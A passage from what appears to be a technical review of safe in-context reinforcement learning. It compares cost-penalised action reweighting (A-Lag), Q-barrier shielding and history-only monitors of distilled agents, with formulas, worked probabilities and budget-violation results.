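where $\pi_{\mathrm T}$ is the teacher's rule, averaged over the two kinds of expert. Suppose the teacher would go left or right with equal probability, and going left leads to the target reward 80% of the time and going right 20%. The ideal network then goes left with probability 0.8. The main comparisons in the study measure return, cost and budget violations, so they do not show how closely the trained network follows this formula.

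The second change, named A-Lag, lowers the probability of actions with high predicted costs:

$$\pi_\lambda(a)\;\propto\;\pi_\theta(a)\,e^{-\lambda\hat c(a)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the network's original distribution and $\hat c(a)$ is its prediction of the action's immediate cost. The multiplier $\lambda$ starts at zero, rises after an episode that exceeds the budget and falls after one that stays below it. If an action has an original probability of 10% and a predicted cost of 2, and all other actions have a predicted cost of zero, a multiplier of 1 reduces its probability to 1.5%.

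A-Lag makes the agent's safety adjustment explicit, but it also adds a quantity that the history does not contain, $\hat c$, which comes from an extra output of the network. A history-only monitor could compute $\lambda$ from the observed costs, given the budget and the update settings, but it would also have to predict $\hat c$.

A-Lag had a lower mean episode cost than Safe AD in all five test environments and a lower final return in four of them. However, mean cost does not show how often an agent exceeds its budget, and the more detailed measures give conflicting results in the two robot-running environments.

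| Environment | Method | Episodes over budget | Average overspend in those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Safe AD | 35.6% | about 6 |
| Ant | A-Lag | 18.4% | about 12 |
| HalfCheetah | Safe AD | 12.3% | about 20 |
| HalfCheetah | A-Lag | 15.8% | about 13 |

In Ant, A-Lag exceeded the budget about half as often but by twice as much. An overseer who wants to prevent any violation would prefer A-Lag there, while one who cares about total overspending would have little reason to prefer either. Kwon and colleagues do not claim that the agent will always stay within its budget.

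In Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, the safeguard looks further ahead. A learned critic estimates each action's total future cost in the episode, $\hat Q(a)$, and the shield compares it with the remaining budget $B$. When the possible actions form a finite list, the new distribution is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{soft}}(a)\;\propto\;\pi_\theta(a)\,\exp\left(-\max\{\hat Q(a)-B,\,0\}\right).$$

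If an action has an original probability of 10% and a predicted cost 3 above the budget, and every other action fits the budget, its probability falls to about 0.55%. The action remains possible, unlike one that an ordinary shield has blocked. A stricter version removes all actions that exceed the budget, but if no action fits, it takes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

The researchers added this shield to SCARED and tested it in versions of the same five environments. In the grid world, it raised mean return from 0.62 to 0.90 and reduced mean cost from 1.66 to 0.87. In HalfCheetah, it reduced cost by 81% but also reduced return by 39%, possibly because the learned model was least accurate there. The researchers prove a limit on how much the safety margin can shrink in one step. This limit depends on the errors of the critic and the learned model, and it does not certify the agent's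 safety over a whole deployment. Because the shield uses the network's own action probabilities, or actions sampled from them, it does not need to identify the implicit algorithm, but it does need more access than a history-only monitor.

### Published systems

A limited literature search found no published system that predicts the next action of an AD or DPT agent from its interaction history alone, though one may exist. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) presents a model with a similar aim, LongNAP, which retrieves relevant parts of a person's past computer activity and predicts what that person will do next. A language model judge rated 17.1% of its predicted sequences as well aligned with what the person did. A computer user has thousands of possible next actions, so this figure is weak evidence of how hard it would be to predict a choice among five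 arms.

The closest work on in-context learners compares networks with known algorithms but does not use those algorithms to monitor the networks. Wurgaft and colleagues accurately predicted transformers' outputs from a mixture of two reference predictors, but in tasks where the outputs did not affect later data. Wu and colleagues compared a network's actions with UCB, which they knew was the source rule because they had trained the network on it. To use UCB as a monitor's reference, they would still have to measure UCB's errors in predicting the network's actions on near-ties, rare actions and histories that UCB would not produce.
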